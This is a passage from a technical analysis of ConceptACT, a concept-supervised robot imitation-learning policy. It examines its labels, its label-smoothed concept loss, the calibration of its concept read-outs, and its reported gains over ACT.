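The policy has to work out different things under the equation and the prose. Under the equation, every red object in the training recordings goes to B, yet the policy has to send red cubes to A, perhaps by generalising from green cubes. Under the prose, every red object in the recordings goes to A, but every cube goes to B. The recordings don't settle where a red cube belongs in either case. A policy that read the cube's colour and shape correctly would still lack the rule that connects them to an area.

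The size of the dataset is also unclear. Ten kinds of object at five locations make 50 combinations, but the appendix lists 42, with 32 for training and 10 for testing. The total of 42 would fit if each of the eight training kinds appeared at only four locations.

In the ordering task, the robot collects three objects from three pickup zones and places them in one area in a valid order from bottom to top. The set must include one or two rectangular blocks, at most two cubes and at most one cylinder. A cylinder can only take the third position, and blocks can only take the first two. Red and green come before yellow, yellow comes before blue, and objects of the same colour must be adjacent. For example, a red block followed by a yellow cube and then a blue cylinder is a valid order. Karalus and Schwenker count 26 valid configurations and used 20 for training and 6 for testing.

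The labels for this task give each object's shape and colour, plus one class for the objects' order. That class has three values, which is too few to distinguish the six possible orders of three objects.

### When the label is the decision

The sorting labels are shape, colour and pickup location in the main text, but shape, colour and target in the hyperparameter table. The target class has two values, presumably Area A and Area B. The published network sizes don't show which list is correct, because replacing five learned concept vectors with two would remove only about 1,500 of some 56 million parameters. The worked example with the blue cube includes a zone label, which makes a target label plausible.

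A target label names the robot's decision, whereas shape and colour labels describe the object being sorted. If the screen shows "red, cube, Area A" and someone asks why the cube is going to Area A, its colour and shape are possible reasons, but "Area A" only repeats what the robot is about to do. A policy could predict its own target perfectly even if it chose the area by the cube's position on the table.

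Such a prediction can still be useful, because an operator who sees "Area B" next to "red, cube" could stop the arm before it makes a mistake. But changing the target by hand from "Area A" to "Area B" amounts to giving the robot a new instruction, whereas changing "red" to "yellow" tests whether the policy sorts by colour.

A target label could also help the policy for reasons that have little to do with colour and shape. Plain ACT has to infer the destination from the demonstrated movements, while a network trained with target labels receives the correct area as a training signal at every timestep, even when the arm is still reaching for the object. The sorting score then partly measures what the network learned directly from the label.

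The ordering task has no such uncertainty, since both the main text and the table list an order label. The other labels might also reveal the order, depending on how the objects are numbered. They do if "object 0" means the first object to be placed, but they are ordinary descriptions if it means the object in a particular pickup zone.

### Labels for single moments

Properties such as "grasped" need labels that change over time, and reinforcement learning can require a very large number of them. An agent that learns by trial and error keeps producing new situations, and standard concept training needs a label for each one. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labels needed for agents that play simple video games through a strict bottleneck. It used 300 to 5,000 labels per game, compared with 1 million to 15 million for an earlier method, and reached nearly the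 maximum reward in all five games.

It saves labels in three ways. The concept network and the decision network take turns to train, with new labels each time. An untrained agent rarely gets past the locked door in the game DoorKey, so labels collected only at the start would include few scenes from the other side. The program also keeps only a random selection of the frames it passes through, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. From the frames that remain, it selects the ones on which several separately trained concept networks disagree most. For a frame $s$ and $N$ networks $\tilde g_i$, the disagreement is

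$$\alpha(s)=1-\max_{c}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}[\tilde g_i(s)=c],$$

where the bracket is 1 if network $i$ predicts the value $c$ and 0 otherwise. If three of five networks predict "open" for the door and two predict "closed", $\alpha$ is 0.4. If all five agree, it is zero, and a label would probably teach them little.

Which of these three techniques matters most depends on the game. The reward fell to 53% of the maximum in a pole-balancing game without the alternating training, to 78% in DoorKey without the random selection of frames, and to 58% in an obstacle-avoidance game without the disagreement measure. The "human" labels in these experiments came from the games' own code or memory, so they contain hardly any of the mistakes a tired person would make.

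Recorded demonstrations do not change while a policy trains, so alternating training would be less necessary in imitation learning. The other two ways of reducing labeling could still apply. Fifty demonstrations of eight seconds contain 20,000 timesteps, but a person might need to mark "grasped" on only a few hundred of them. Karalus and Schwenker discuss LICORICE as related work but label whole episodes.

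A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, could do the labelling instead. Ye and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It mislabelled 13% of the concept values in the obstacle game and 30% in DoorKey, but over 80% in Boxing and Pong, where a concept can have hundreds of possible values. Agents trained on these labels earned 88% of the maximum reward in the obstacle game and 83% in DoorKey, but less than a quarter in the other three games.

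In DoorKey, the trained network had a concept error of 31%, about the same as GPT-4o's, so training passed on the mistakes rather than averaging them out. The agent still did fairly well. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use concepts as explanations, because the agent's success didn't reveal how many of its concepts were wrong.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in image classifiers. It compared labels from three vision-language models with the true labels, using precision (the share of images labelled "red" that show red) and recall (the share of images showing red that were labelled "red"). On bird photographs, the best model had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On simple computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, no model had a precision above 0.32.

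The poor result on the simpler pictures matters for ConceptACT, which needs labels for colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the scenes' artificial look caused the errors, since the models must have seen ordinary colours and shapes many times in training. They also note that larger models might do better, and newer ones probably would. But a close-up from a gripper camera is also an unusual picture, so engineers would need to check a sample of the labels by hand.

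The classifiers had to detect a red pill-shaped object in the artificial scenes. One classifier, trained with a vision-language model's scores instead of true labels, reached an F1 score of 0.96 on this task. It scored only 0.31 on a measure of concept accuracy where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 for a classifier trained on the true labels.

### Concepts without names

Some methods use no labels and instead look for recurring patterns in the recordings. *AutoCGP*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, derives manipulation concepts from the robot's proprioceptive states, which are what it senses of its own body, such as joint positions. They argue that this avoids the ambiguities of human words. These concepts can change during a demonstration, and one might correspond to reaching or lifting, which ConceptACT's labels cannot express.

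Like ACT's style network, however, a method that relies on joint positions cannot learn colours, so it could discover "moving towards A" but not "red". *HiMaCon* uses several kinds of sensor data, so it could in principle learn visual properties too.

To name such concepts, someone would have to watch the moments when each one is active, propose a name such as "lifting", and check it against new recordings. This check still requires labels, although far fewer than training would. Some concepts may not fit any short name, because these methods select patterns that help the robot, whether or not people have words for them.

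### Accuracy and base rates

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) gives the clearest figure for concept accuracy on robot data. Its system is a world model, not an imitation-learning policy. The world model is a network that predicts what the robot will see next and what reward will follow, and a reinforcement-learning agent practises on those predictions. Balloch first trained the world model on LIBERO-90, a collection of 90 simulated pick-and-place tasks with 50 human demonstrations each.

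The labels mainly list which objects are present. They are multi-hot, meaning several entries can be 1 at once, because a scene can contain both a bowl and a mug. At least one label, "grasped", describes a state instead. The concept predictions averaged 91.9% accuracy on validation data. Many of the objects were small or partly hidden, and Balloch takes the figure as evidence that a network can learn difficult concepts.

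How impressive this is depends on how often each object appears. If a concept is true in a fraction $p$ of the frames, a program that ignores the image and always gives the more common answer is correct with frequency $\max(p,1-p)$. Suppose the list has forty objects and a little over three are in view at a time. An object is then present in about 8% of frames on average, and always answering "absent" is about 92% accurate. A concept such as "robot present", Balloch's example, is probably true in nearly every frame and would raise the average further.

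Balloch gives no base rates, so we can't tell how far the network improves on such a program. The validation data also came from the same collection as the training data. If both cover the same tasks, the network could recognise a familiar scene and label the objects usually found there without detecting the mug. However, the images that the world model predicts from its bottleneck show the main objects clearly, which suggests that the bottleneck retains information about them. Some of that information may come from an additional vector, which Balloch included in the bottleneck for whatever the named concepts leave out.

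For this reason, Debole and colleagues reject plain accuracy as a measure for rare concepts. The problem is visible in recall, because a program that always answers "absent" has a recall of zero for every object.

Karalus and Schwenker don't report concept accuracy for either version of ConceptACT. They measure the robot's task scores and its loss on held-out recordings, so we can't tell from their results how often the read-out would correctly identify, for example, a red cube.

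Colour accuracy would be easier to interpret than Balloch's figure, because the colour class has four values and none of them dominates. If the eight kinds of training object appeared equally often, always answering "green" would be right 37.5% of the time, so 92% accuracy would be strong evidence that the network detects colour. The target class is less balanced, since the equation's rule would make "Area B" the right answer for 75% of those training objects.

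Red cubes would be the most informative test, because training included red blocks, red cylinders and cubes of other colours, but never a red cube. If the network had learned to recognise "red" partly from the shapes that came with it, the read-out could be accurate on familiar objects but wrong on the ones Karalus and Schwenker used to score the robot.

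## Per-class cross-entropy with label smoothing

The concept loss, the formula used to correct the network's weights when a prediction is wrong, partly determines how well the read-out learns to recognise red. Karalus and Schwenker use cross-entropy with label smoothing, a common choice for image classifiers, and apply it to each concept class separately. In ConceptACT-Heads, where small classifiers predict the concepts, the loss works as usual. In the concept-attention version, the published equations apply a softmax twice, which limits how far the predictions can move and leaves label smoothing with very little effect.

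### From a label to a correction

Suppose the current timestep comes from a recording with a red cube. The colour head outputs four logits $v_k$, one for each colour, and the program computes the loss as follows.

1. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k=e^{v_k}/\sum_i e^{v_i}$, which are positive and sum to one.
2. Label smoothing softens the one-hot label $c$ into a target $q_k=(1-\epsilon)\,c_k+\epsilon/K$, where $K$ is the number of values in the class. With four colours and $\epsilon=0.1$, the target is 0.925 for red and 0.025 for each of the others.
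3. Cross-entropy compares the target with the prediction: $L=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$.
4. The program does the same for every other concept class, adds up the results, and averages over the timesteps in the batch.
5. It multiplies this sum by a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 and adds it to the ACT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total}=\mathcal{L}_{ACT}+0.2\sum_j L_j.$$

These choices are conventional. *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty in machine learning, defines smoothing the same way and also sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1, which *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) calls the standard value. Karalus and Schwenker give this value only for ConceptACT-Heads, but the calculations below assume it for both versions.

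To see what the loss does to the logits, substitute the softmax into step 3. Since $\log p_k=v_k-\log\sum_i e^{v_i}$ and the targets sum to one,

$$L=\log\sum_i e^{v_i}-\sum_k q_k v_k,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k}=p_k-q_k.$$

The gradient is the prediction minus the target. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, so the logit of a colour with too little probability goes up. The four gradients sum to zero, so the loss can't raise the logit for red without lowering the logit of at least one other colour.

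The following table shows this for a red cube when the other three logits are equal. The "gap" is how far the red logit is above them, and a "hard" label is the one-hot label without smoothing.

| Gap | Probability of red | Loss, smoothed | Loss, hard | Gradient on red, smoothed | Gradient on red, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.386 | 1.386 | −0.675 | −0.750 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.491 | 0.341 | −0.214 | −0.289 |
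| 3.61 | 0.925 | 0.349 | 0.078 | 0 | −0.075 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.395 | 0.020 | +0.055 | −0.020 |

With the smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln(0.925/0.025)=\ln 37$, or about 3.61. The loss there is about 0.349, which is the entropy of the target, so no prediction can make it lower. If the gap grows past this, to 5 for example, the gradient changes sign and training pulls the red logit back down. With the hard label, the gradient approaches zero but never reaches it, so the gap can keep growing as long as training continues. This growth is called saturation, and the main purpose of smoothing is to prevent it.

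*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), which is about language models, writes the smoothed loss in a form that makes the pull visible. Apart from constants, it equals

$$L_{hard}+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,D_{KL}(u\,\Vert\,p),$$

where $u$ gives every value the same probability. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the second term has a weight of one ninth. It is zero when the network gives each colour 25% and grows as any colour's probability approaches zero.

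The target of 0.925 assumes that the image determines the concept's value. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent et al., 2024) shows that when it doesn't, the best prediction is a softened version of the true probabilities. If $\bar\pi_k$ is the true probability of value $k$ given the image, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is $(1-\epsilon)\bar\pi_k+\epsilon/K$. For example, the image may not determine the pickup location, because the arm soon carries the object away from it. If the remaining clues make two of the five locations equally likely, the best prediction is 0.47 for each of those two and 0.02 for each of the other three.

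### Why each class has its own softmax

The main alternative is binary cross-entropy, which treats every concept value as a separate yes-or-no question. Each logit goes through its own sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1, and its gradient depends only on its own prediction and label. This suits the bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' classifier or Balloch's lists of objects in a scene, where several entries can be true at once. For the colour of one cube, it allows contradictory outputs such as "blue 0.9, green 0.8". The training labels would discourage such outputs, but the network could still produce them for a new object.

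A softmax over the four colours treats them as mutually exclusive. It only makes their scores sum to one, so "red 0.5, yellow 0.5" is still possible, although Karalus and Schwenker write that their loss enforces exactly one active concept per class. The network also cannot reject all four colours. A purple cube or an empty table still gets scores that sum to one, whereas four sigmoid outputs could all be close to zero. For a robot that may meet unfamiliar objects, a "none of these" value might be worth adding, though it would need its own labelled recordings.

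The original Concept Transformer uses one softmax across all concepts and a squared-error loss, $\lVert A-H\rVert_F^2$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $H$ the desired ones. The softmax forces each token's weights to sum to one, which causes a problem when two concepts are true together. If $H$ contains a 1 for both "red" and "cube", as in Karalus and Schwenker's description, the lowest error a token can reach is 0.5, with a weight of 0.5 on each concept, even though both concepts are right. Rigotti and colleagues call $H$ a desired distribution, and the problem disappears if its rows also sum to one. But then the meaning of a 0.5 weight on "red" depends on how many other concepts are true.

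Squared error also gives weak corrections when the network is confidently wrong. For one softmax with a hard label, its gradient is

$$2p_k\Big[(p_k-c_k)-\sum_i p_i\,(p_i-c_i)\Big].$$

The factor $p_k$ makes the squared-error gradient on a logit small when its class has a low probability. Suppose the cube is red, but the green logit is 5 and the others are 0, so red has probability 0.0066. The squared-error gradient on the red logit is about −0.026, while smoothed cross-entropy gives −0.92, about 36 times as much. A network can still learn from squared error, but it recovers slowly from confident mistakes.

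### The weight of 0.2

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the concept labels influence the parts of the encoder that the action loss also trains. Rigotti and colleagues tested five values of $\lambda$ on their photographs of everyday objects.

| $\lambda$ | Concept error (mean squared) | Classification loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2463 | 0.1475 | 61.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1152 | 0.1526 | 60.1% |
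| 1 | 0.0855 | 0.1530 | 61.3% |
| 2 | 0.0737 | 0.1596 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 0.0596 | 0.1734 | 61.2% |

Raising the supervision weight from 0 to 0.5 removed more than half of the concept error, and further increases had much less effect. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but the classification loss rose by 18%. This loss also depends on how much probability the classifier gives the correct answer, so supervision made the classifier worse in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

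These values are of little help in judging whether 0.2 is a good choice for ConceptACT, because the two methods balance different losses. Rigotti and colleagues balanced a squared error against a classification loss, whereas ConceptACT balances cross-entropy against an L1 distance between joint positions. The size of that distance depends on how the program scales the joints, so measuring them in different units would change the relative influence of the concepts even with $\lambda$ fixed.

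The number of concept classes also affects the size of the concept loss, because Karalus and Schwenker add the per-class losses instead of averaging them. A network that gives each of a class's $K$ values the same probability has a loss of $\ln K$ for that class. In the sorting task, with three shapes, four colours and two target areas, the sum is 3.18, or 0.64 after weighting. The seven classes of the ordering task give 8.55, or 1.71 after weighting. At the start of training, the concept labels therefore contribute about 2.7 times as much to the total loss in the ordering task as in the sorting task, although the hyperparameter table lists the same weight of 0.2 for both.

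Smoothing also adds a constant to the total loss. In the sorting task, this would be about 0.17 even if the concept heads predicted perfectly. The constant does not affect training, but it makes ConceptACT's total loss look worse than plain ACT's when their actions are equally good.

### Averaged attention and the second softmax

Everything so far applies to ConceptACT-Heads, whose logits can take any value. In the concept-attention version, the read-out is the average of the attention weights over the $S$ tokens, an operation known as mean pooling:

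$$\hat c_k=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\alpha_{sk}.$$

Karalus and Schwenker explain that the tokens together describe a single moment, so the network should produce a single prediction for it. They call $\hat c$ the "predicted logits" and apply a softmax to it in the loss. But its four values have already been through a softmax, so they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one, whereas logits can be any real numbers.

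If every token puts all its weight on red, then $\hat c=(1,0,0,0)$ and the gap between red and the other colours is 1. It can't be larger. The second softmax turns this into a probability for red of

$$\frac{e}{e+3}\approx 0.475,$$

with about 0.175 for each of the other colours. The loss is then $\ln(e+3)-0.925\approx 0.819$. A network that has learned nothing about colour starts at 1.386 in both versions. The heads can go down to 0.349, while the concept-attention version has to stop at 0.819. Classes of other sizes have different limits, all calculated for $\epsilon=0.1$:

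| Concept class | Values | Lowest loss, free logits | Highest probability, averaged attention | Lowest loss, averaged attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target area | 2 | 0.199 | 0.731 | 0.363 |
| Shape | 3 | 0.291 | 0.576 | 0.618 |
| Colour | 4 | 0.349 | 0.475 | 0.819 |
| Pickup location | 5 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.985 |

These limits follow from the printed equations. Nobody has measured them on the robot, and the program may not follow the equations exactly. The paper describes the logits as "obtained by passing the mean-pooled concept output" without specifying what the output passes through. A learned linear layer there would produce free logits again. The program could also skip the second softmax and use the averages directly as probabilities, in which case the lowest loss would be 0.349, as with the heads. The training code or a later version of the paper could show what the program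 does. A training log might too, since the colour loss cannot fall below 0.819 if the program follows the equations exactly and $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

If they are exact, smoothing does very little. It is meant to reverse the gradient once red's probability exceeds 0.925, but the probability never gets past 0.475. With all the attention on red, the gradient with respect to red's average weight is still −0.450, compared with −0.525 for a hard label. Smoothing weakens the push towards red by a seventh at that point and by a tenth at the start of training. For four colours, the best solution would keep some attention away from red only if $\epsilon$ exceeded $4/(e+3)$, or about 0.70. The scores inside the attention layer can therefore saturate just as they would without smoothing.

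The extra softmax also brings back the weak corrections of squared error. Let $u_{sk}$ be the attention score of token $s$ for colour $k$ before the first softmax, and let $g_k$ be the prediction after the second softmax minus the target. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{sk}}=\frac{\alpha_{sk}}{S}\Big(g_k-\sum_i\alpha_{si}\,g_i\Big).$$

Here too, a weight close to zero makes the gradient close to zero. In the earlier example, the network was confident that a red cube was green. If every token's attention weights equal the probabilities from that example, the gradients on the red scores add up to only −0.0078 over all the tokens, less than a hundredth of the −0.92 that the heads would receive. Using the averages directly as probabilities would solve this. When all the tokens agree, the gradients on their scores would again add up to the prediction minus the target, which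 is −0.92 here.

### Why the attention map need not show the cube

The average for red is 1 only if every token has a weight of 1 for red, including the tokens for bare table, the background, the joint state and the style variable.

Suppose instead that attention works the way a person would expect from a heat map. The cube covers 12 of the 600 image cells, the 12 corresponding tokens put all their weight on red, and the other 590 tokens divide theirs evenly among the four colours. The average is then 0.265 for red and 0.245 for each of the others. After the second softmax, red has a probability of 25.4%, and the loss is 1.373, only slightly below the 1.386 of a network that cannot detect colour at all. Although the map is accurate, training would push the background tokens towards red to reduce the loss.

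The background tokens can predict "red" because earlier encoder layers have already given them information about the cube. A well-trained layer could therefore produce a map that labels the whole table "red". This wouldn't mean that the policy confuses the table with the cube.

Removing the second softmax would not change this by much. The best average for red would be 0.925, which still requires high weights from nearly all the tokens. A learned layer after the average could remove this requirement by multiplying the 0.02 difference between red and the other colours by about 180 to reach the ideal gap of 3.61.

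Rigotti and colleagues instead split the concepts in their bird classifier between two layers. They trained one on image patches to predict properties of particular body parts, using labels that mark where each part is. The other predicted properties of the whole bird from only a single summary token, so neither layer had to infer a bird's overall shape from a patch that shows only sky. ConceptACT's labels contain no locations, so a model with the same division would predict all colours and shapes from a summary token, much as ConceptACT-Heads does.

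### Using the read-out as a confidence signal

An operator might want the robot to stop and ask for help when its prediction of an object's colour is uncertain. This requires the displayed score to reflect how likely the prediction is to be right, which label smoothing affects in more than one way.

One requirement is calibration, meaning that about 80% of the scenes in which the read-out gives "red" a score of 80% should show a red object. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) defines it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these differences, with more weight given to fuller bins.

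Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that smoothing improved calibration. Networks trained without it tend to be more confident than they are accurate, and smoothing lowers their confidence. But it does so on easy and difficult examples alike, which can be a disadvantage on a simple task. If a colour head is right in 99 of 100 scenes but has learned to output a confidence of 0.925 each time, its calibration error is 6.5 percentage points, all due to underconfidence.

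More recent methods try to avoid this. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) adjust the amount of smoothing for each example during training, using the length of the network's internal feature vector to estimate whether the network is over- or underconfident. They report lower calibration errors on image benchmarks with no loss of accuracy. Label relaxation, described in *probly*, replaces the single smoothed target with a range of acceptable predictions. With its parameter set to 0.1, the loss for a red cube is zero as long as the other three colours have a combined probability of at most 0.1. A head that outputs 0.99 for red would then keep that output, whereas smoothing would pull it back to 0.925.

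Smoothing and relaxation both treat doubtful labels the same as clear ones. A demonstrator might call a turquoise block "green" where someone else would say "blue", but the target for "green" is still 0.925, the same as for an obviously green block. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* examines several ways to vary smoothing when recalibrating a trained classifier, including one that smooths more where the classifier's own predictions are more spread out. On a language task, the error after recalibrating with this method was 3.17% for one model and 8.58% for another. The paper's explanation is that a very confident model's predictions reveal little about whether people would disagree.

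Smoothing also pulls examples of the same class into tight clusters and removes information about similarities between classes from the logits, as Müller and colleagues found. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) describes each example as being pushed towards equal distance from all the other classes, but also reports that similar classes became easier to tell apart. For a colour head, this could mean fewer confusions between red and yellow but a less useful second choice. An operator might learn something from seeing "yellow" ranked second for an orange-red cube, but the smoothed target gives yellow, green and blue 0.025 each.

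Deciding when to stop the robot is a form of selective classification, in which the system accepts its most confident predictions and passes the rest to a person. The share it accepts is called its coverage. Stopping at the right moments depends less on the exact confidence percentages than on their order, so a badly calibrated score can still work well if wrong predictions consistently get lower scores than right ones.

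Xia and colleagues found that smoothing damages this order. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and a street-scene model that labels every pixel, changing only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the models had to make a prediction for every input. But when at most 1% of accepted predictions could be wrong, the smoothed ImageNet models could accept almost none. In one street scene, both the smoothed and the unsmoothed model labelled part of a pavement as road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident about it.

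Their explanation comes from the gradient. Compared with hard labels, smoothing adds

$$\epsilon\left(\bar\pi_k-\frac1K\right)$$

to the gradient on logit $k$. Suppose a colour head predicts "red". If red is certainly correct, the addition is 0.075 and pushes the red logit down. If red has a 50% chance of being correct, the addition is only 0.025. If red is certainly wrong, it is −0.025, which pushes the logit up. Smoothing therefore takes more confidence away from predictions that are probably right than from those that are probably wrong. In a network that fitted all the data equally well, the order would survive, but real networks fit some kinds of examples better than others.

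The effect is larger on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with sketches of the same categories, which the network had never trained on, and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence. Without smoothing, 1.2% of the accepted photographs and 6.4% of the accepted sketches were wrong. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the error rates were 2.3% and 17.8%. These numbers don't carry over to ConceptACT-Heads, because it chooses among four colours rather than 1,000 categories, and a red cube is a much smaller change for a robot that has already handled red cylinders and green cubes than a sketch is for a network trained on photographs. The argument from the gradient still applies because it depends only on the loss.

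If the equations of the concept-attention version are exact, it also has no number to display that can be read as a probability. It could display either the average attention or the output of the second softmax. Suppose glare leaves red and green as the only candidates. With a 60% chance of red, the loss is lowest when the average attention on red is about 0.79. Once the chance exceeds about two thirds, the average that minimizes the loss is 1. A screen showing the averages would therefore give "red 1.00" both for an obvious red cube and for one with a 30% chance of being green. A screen showing the output of the second softmax would never go above 0.475, so a robot set to pause below 50% would pause at every object.

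For networks with free logits, Xia and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean from the logits, dividing them by their overall size (a $p$-norm), and using the largest result as the confidence score. This needs no retraining. It recovered most of what their models had lost through smoothing and made little difference to models trained without it. Engineers could do the same with ConceptACT-Heads, but they would have to choose the exponent $p$ on separate validation recordings. These should include some new combinations of colour and shape, because an exponent that works for familiar objects may not help detect mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

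## What concept supervision does to task performance

Karalus and Schwenker present concept labels mainly as a way to train a robot with fewer demonstrations and less computation. With the concept-attention layer, their policy did better than plain ACT on both counts. With the same labels but concept heads instead, it did worse than plain ACT in most comparisons. They conclude that how a network integrates concepts matters more than whether it has them. The experiments support part of this conclusion, but no run separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the layer.

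### The robot and the scores

The robot is one of two identical SO-100 arms, which serve as leader and follower. At run time, the policy predicts 100 joint targets from a single observation, and the arm carries out all of them before the policy receives new images. The arm carries out fifty targets a second, so the policy receives new images every two seconds, about four times in an eight-second attempt.

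The sorting tests used the held-out red cubes and yellow blocks at five locations each, for ten combinations, and each evaluation consisted of ten attempts. An attempt scores 0 if the robot fails to grasp the object, 1 if it grasps the object but fails to place it, 2 if it places it in the wrong area, and 3 if it places it in the right one. In the ordering task, each object in its proper position earns two of the six possible points, with deductions for broken rules and failed placements.

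Karalus and Schwenker measured sample efficiency and learning speed in separate experiments. For sample efficiency, they trained each method on both tasks with varying amounts of demonstration data and ten random seeds (a seed fixes chance elements of training, such as the initial weights). For learning speed, they used all the data from the sorting task and five seeds, and tested the robot every 3,000 training steps.

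They report the results with two measures that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended for comparing reinforcement-learning agents. The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a randomly chosen run of method $X$ scores higher than a randomly chosen run of method $Y$. With $N$ runs of one and $K$ runs of the other, it is

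$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}S(x_i,y_j),$$

where $S$ is 1 if $x_i$ is higher, 0 if it is lower, and ½ for a tie. Ten runs of each method give 100 pairs. If ConceptACT wins 66 of them, the probability is 0.66. A value of 0.5 means that neither method has an advantage. The measure ignores the size of the difference, so winning by a hair counts as much as winning by two points.

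The *optimality gap* does measure size, as the average amount by which a method falls short of a target score, usually 1 after rescaling. No score here can exceed 1, so the gap is 1 minus the mean.

### What the experiments found

The probabilities of improvement for the two tasks together were as follows.

| Comparison | Probability of improvement | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concept attention over ACT | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
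| Concept attention over LAV-ACT, specific | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.79 |
| Concept attention over LAV-ACT, generic | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Concept attention over concept heads | 0.84 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Concept heads over ACT | 0.24 | 0.17 to 0.32 |

The concept-attention version beat ACT in about two out of three comparisons. The confidence interval excludes 0.5, so the advantage is statistically significant by the usual criterion. Agarwal and colleagues also mention a stricter criterion, which counts a result as meaningful only if the upper end of the interval exceeds 0.75. Here the upper end is exactly 0.75.

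The heads did worse than Karalus and Schwenker suggest when they write of "minimal improvement" over ACT. The heads' probability of beating ACT was 0.24, so plain ACT did better in about three comparisons in four. On this measure, adding heads hurt ACT more consistently than adding the attention layer helped it. The heads did worse in the ordering task, where their probability of beating ACT was 0.13, than in sorting, where it was 0.31. The 0.84 in the table therefore reflects the weakness of the heads at least as much as the strength of the attention layer.

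In the learning-speed experiment, the optimality gap was 0.549 for ACT (interval 0.48 to 0.58), 0.515 for the heads (0.45 to 0.56) and 0.317 for concept attention (0.27 to 0.40). The intervals for ACT and the heads mostly overlap, while the interval for concept attention lies below both. So the heads did no visible harm when the policy had all the sorting demonstrations.

These gaps average over every test during training, so a method that reaches the same final score sooner gets a smaller gap. They do not measure how good the finished policies were. Karalus and Schwenker report that the difference shrank later in training, which they attribute to the task's simplicity.

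### How much training time the layer saves

Karalus and Schwenker report that the concept-attention version reached its final performance about 6,000 steps before ACT did, and call this a 40% reduction in training time. For both figures to be right, ACT must have needed about 15,000 steps, but the same passage describes a training run of only 10,000. In a run of that length, finishing 6,000 steps earlier would reduce training time by at least 60%.

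The hyperparameter table's maximum of 30,000 steps is probably correct. It fits ten epochs with a robot test every 3,000 steps, and it is long enough for ACT to reach its final level at 15,000 steps and ConceptACT at 9,000. But because the tests were 3,000 steps apart, each policy could have done so at any point since the previous test. The saving could therefore be anywhere from about 3,000 to 9,000 steps, or roughly 25% to 60%. Each step also takes somewhat longer in the larger network, so the percentage saving in training time is smaller.

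ACT may have needed more training. *RAM* (2024), a project on transferring manipulation skills from retrieved examples, trained ACT for 200,000 steps with the same batch size of eight. Its learning rate was a third of the one used here, which accounts for part of the difference in steps. If ACT catches up after 30,000 steps, the layer still saves computation, but it doesn't teach the robot anything that ACT cannot learn from the same recordings.

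### The labels or the layer

Karalus and Schwenker argue that if concept information alone had produced the gain, the heads would have performed about as well as the attention layer. This is a fair argument against the idea that concept labels help however a network uses them. But it doesn't show that the attention layer needs the labels, because the experiment didn't test that layer without them.

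| | No concept labels | Concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| ACT's encoder | ACT | Heads: beat ACT with probability 0.24 |
| With the concept-attention layer | No result | Concept attention: beats ACT with probability 0.66 |

The missing run only requires setting the weight of the concept loss to zero. If that policy also beat ACT with a probability near 0.66, the labels would have contributed nothing and the improvement would be due to the network's architecture. If it did no better than ACT, there would be much stronger evidence that the labels help.

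Rigotti and colleagues did run this comparison for their image classifier, and concept supervision did not make it more accurate on everyday objects. That result is a reason for caution about ConceptACT, but the two cases are not closely parallel because ConceptACT's tests use new combinations of colour and shape. A network that has learned "red" and "cube" from separate labels might well do better on its first red cube.

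The layer could help on its own because it makes the network larger and perhaps deeper. The concept-attention version has 56.1 million parameters in sorting and 61.3 million in ordering, compared with ACT's 51.6 million. Both figures fit an added layer better than a replacement. For ordering, the published equations give about 59.2 million parameters if the concept layer was added to the original four encoder layers and about 54.9 million if it replaced one of them. If it was added, a fair baseline would be ACT with five encoder layers, which Karalus and Schwenker did not test.

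I would not expect 9% more parameters to make a large difference by sheer number, and the language-conditioned baseline gives some support for this.

LAV-ACT has 151.8 million parameters, nearly three times as many as ACT, yet it performed worse than the concept-attention version more often than ACT did. But part of LAV-ACT is Voltron, an encoder that stays frozen during training on the demonstrations, so the model's total size is weak evidence of what an extra trainable layer can do.

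### Why the heads may have done badly

The inference about integration also depends on the heads being a fair test of the alternative, and they may have failed for reasons that have little to do with their position in the network.

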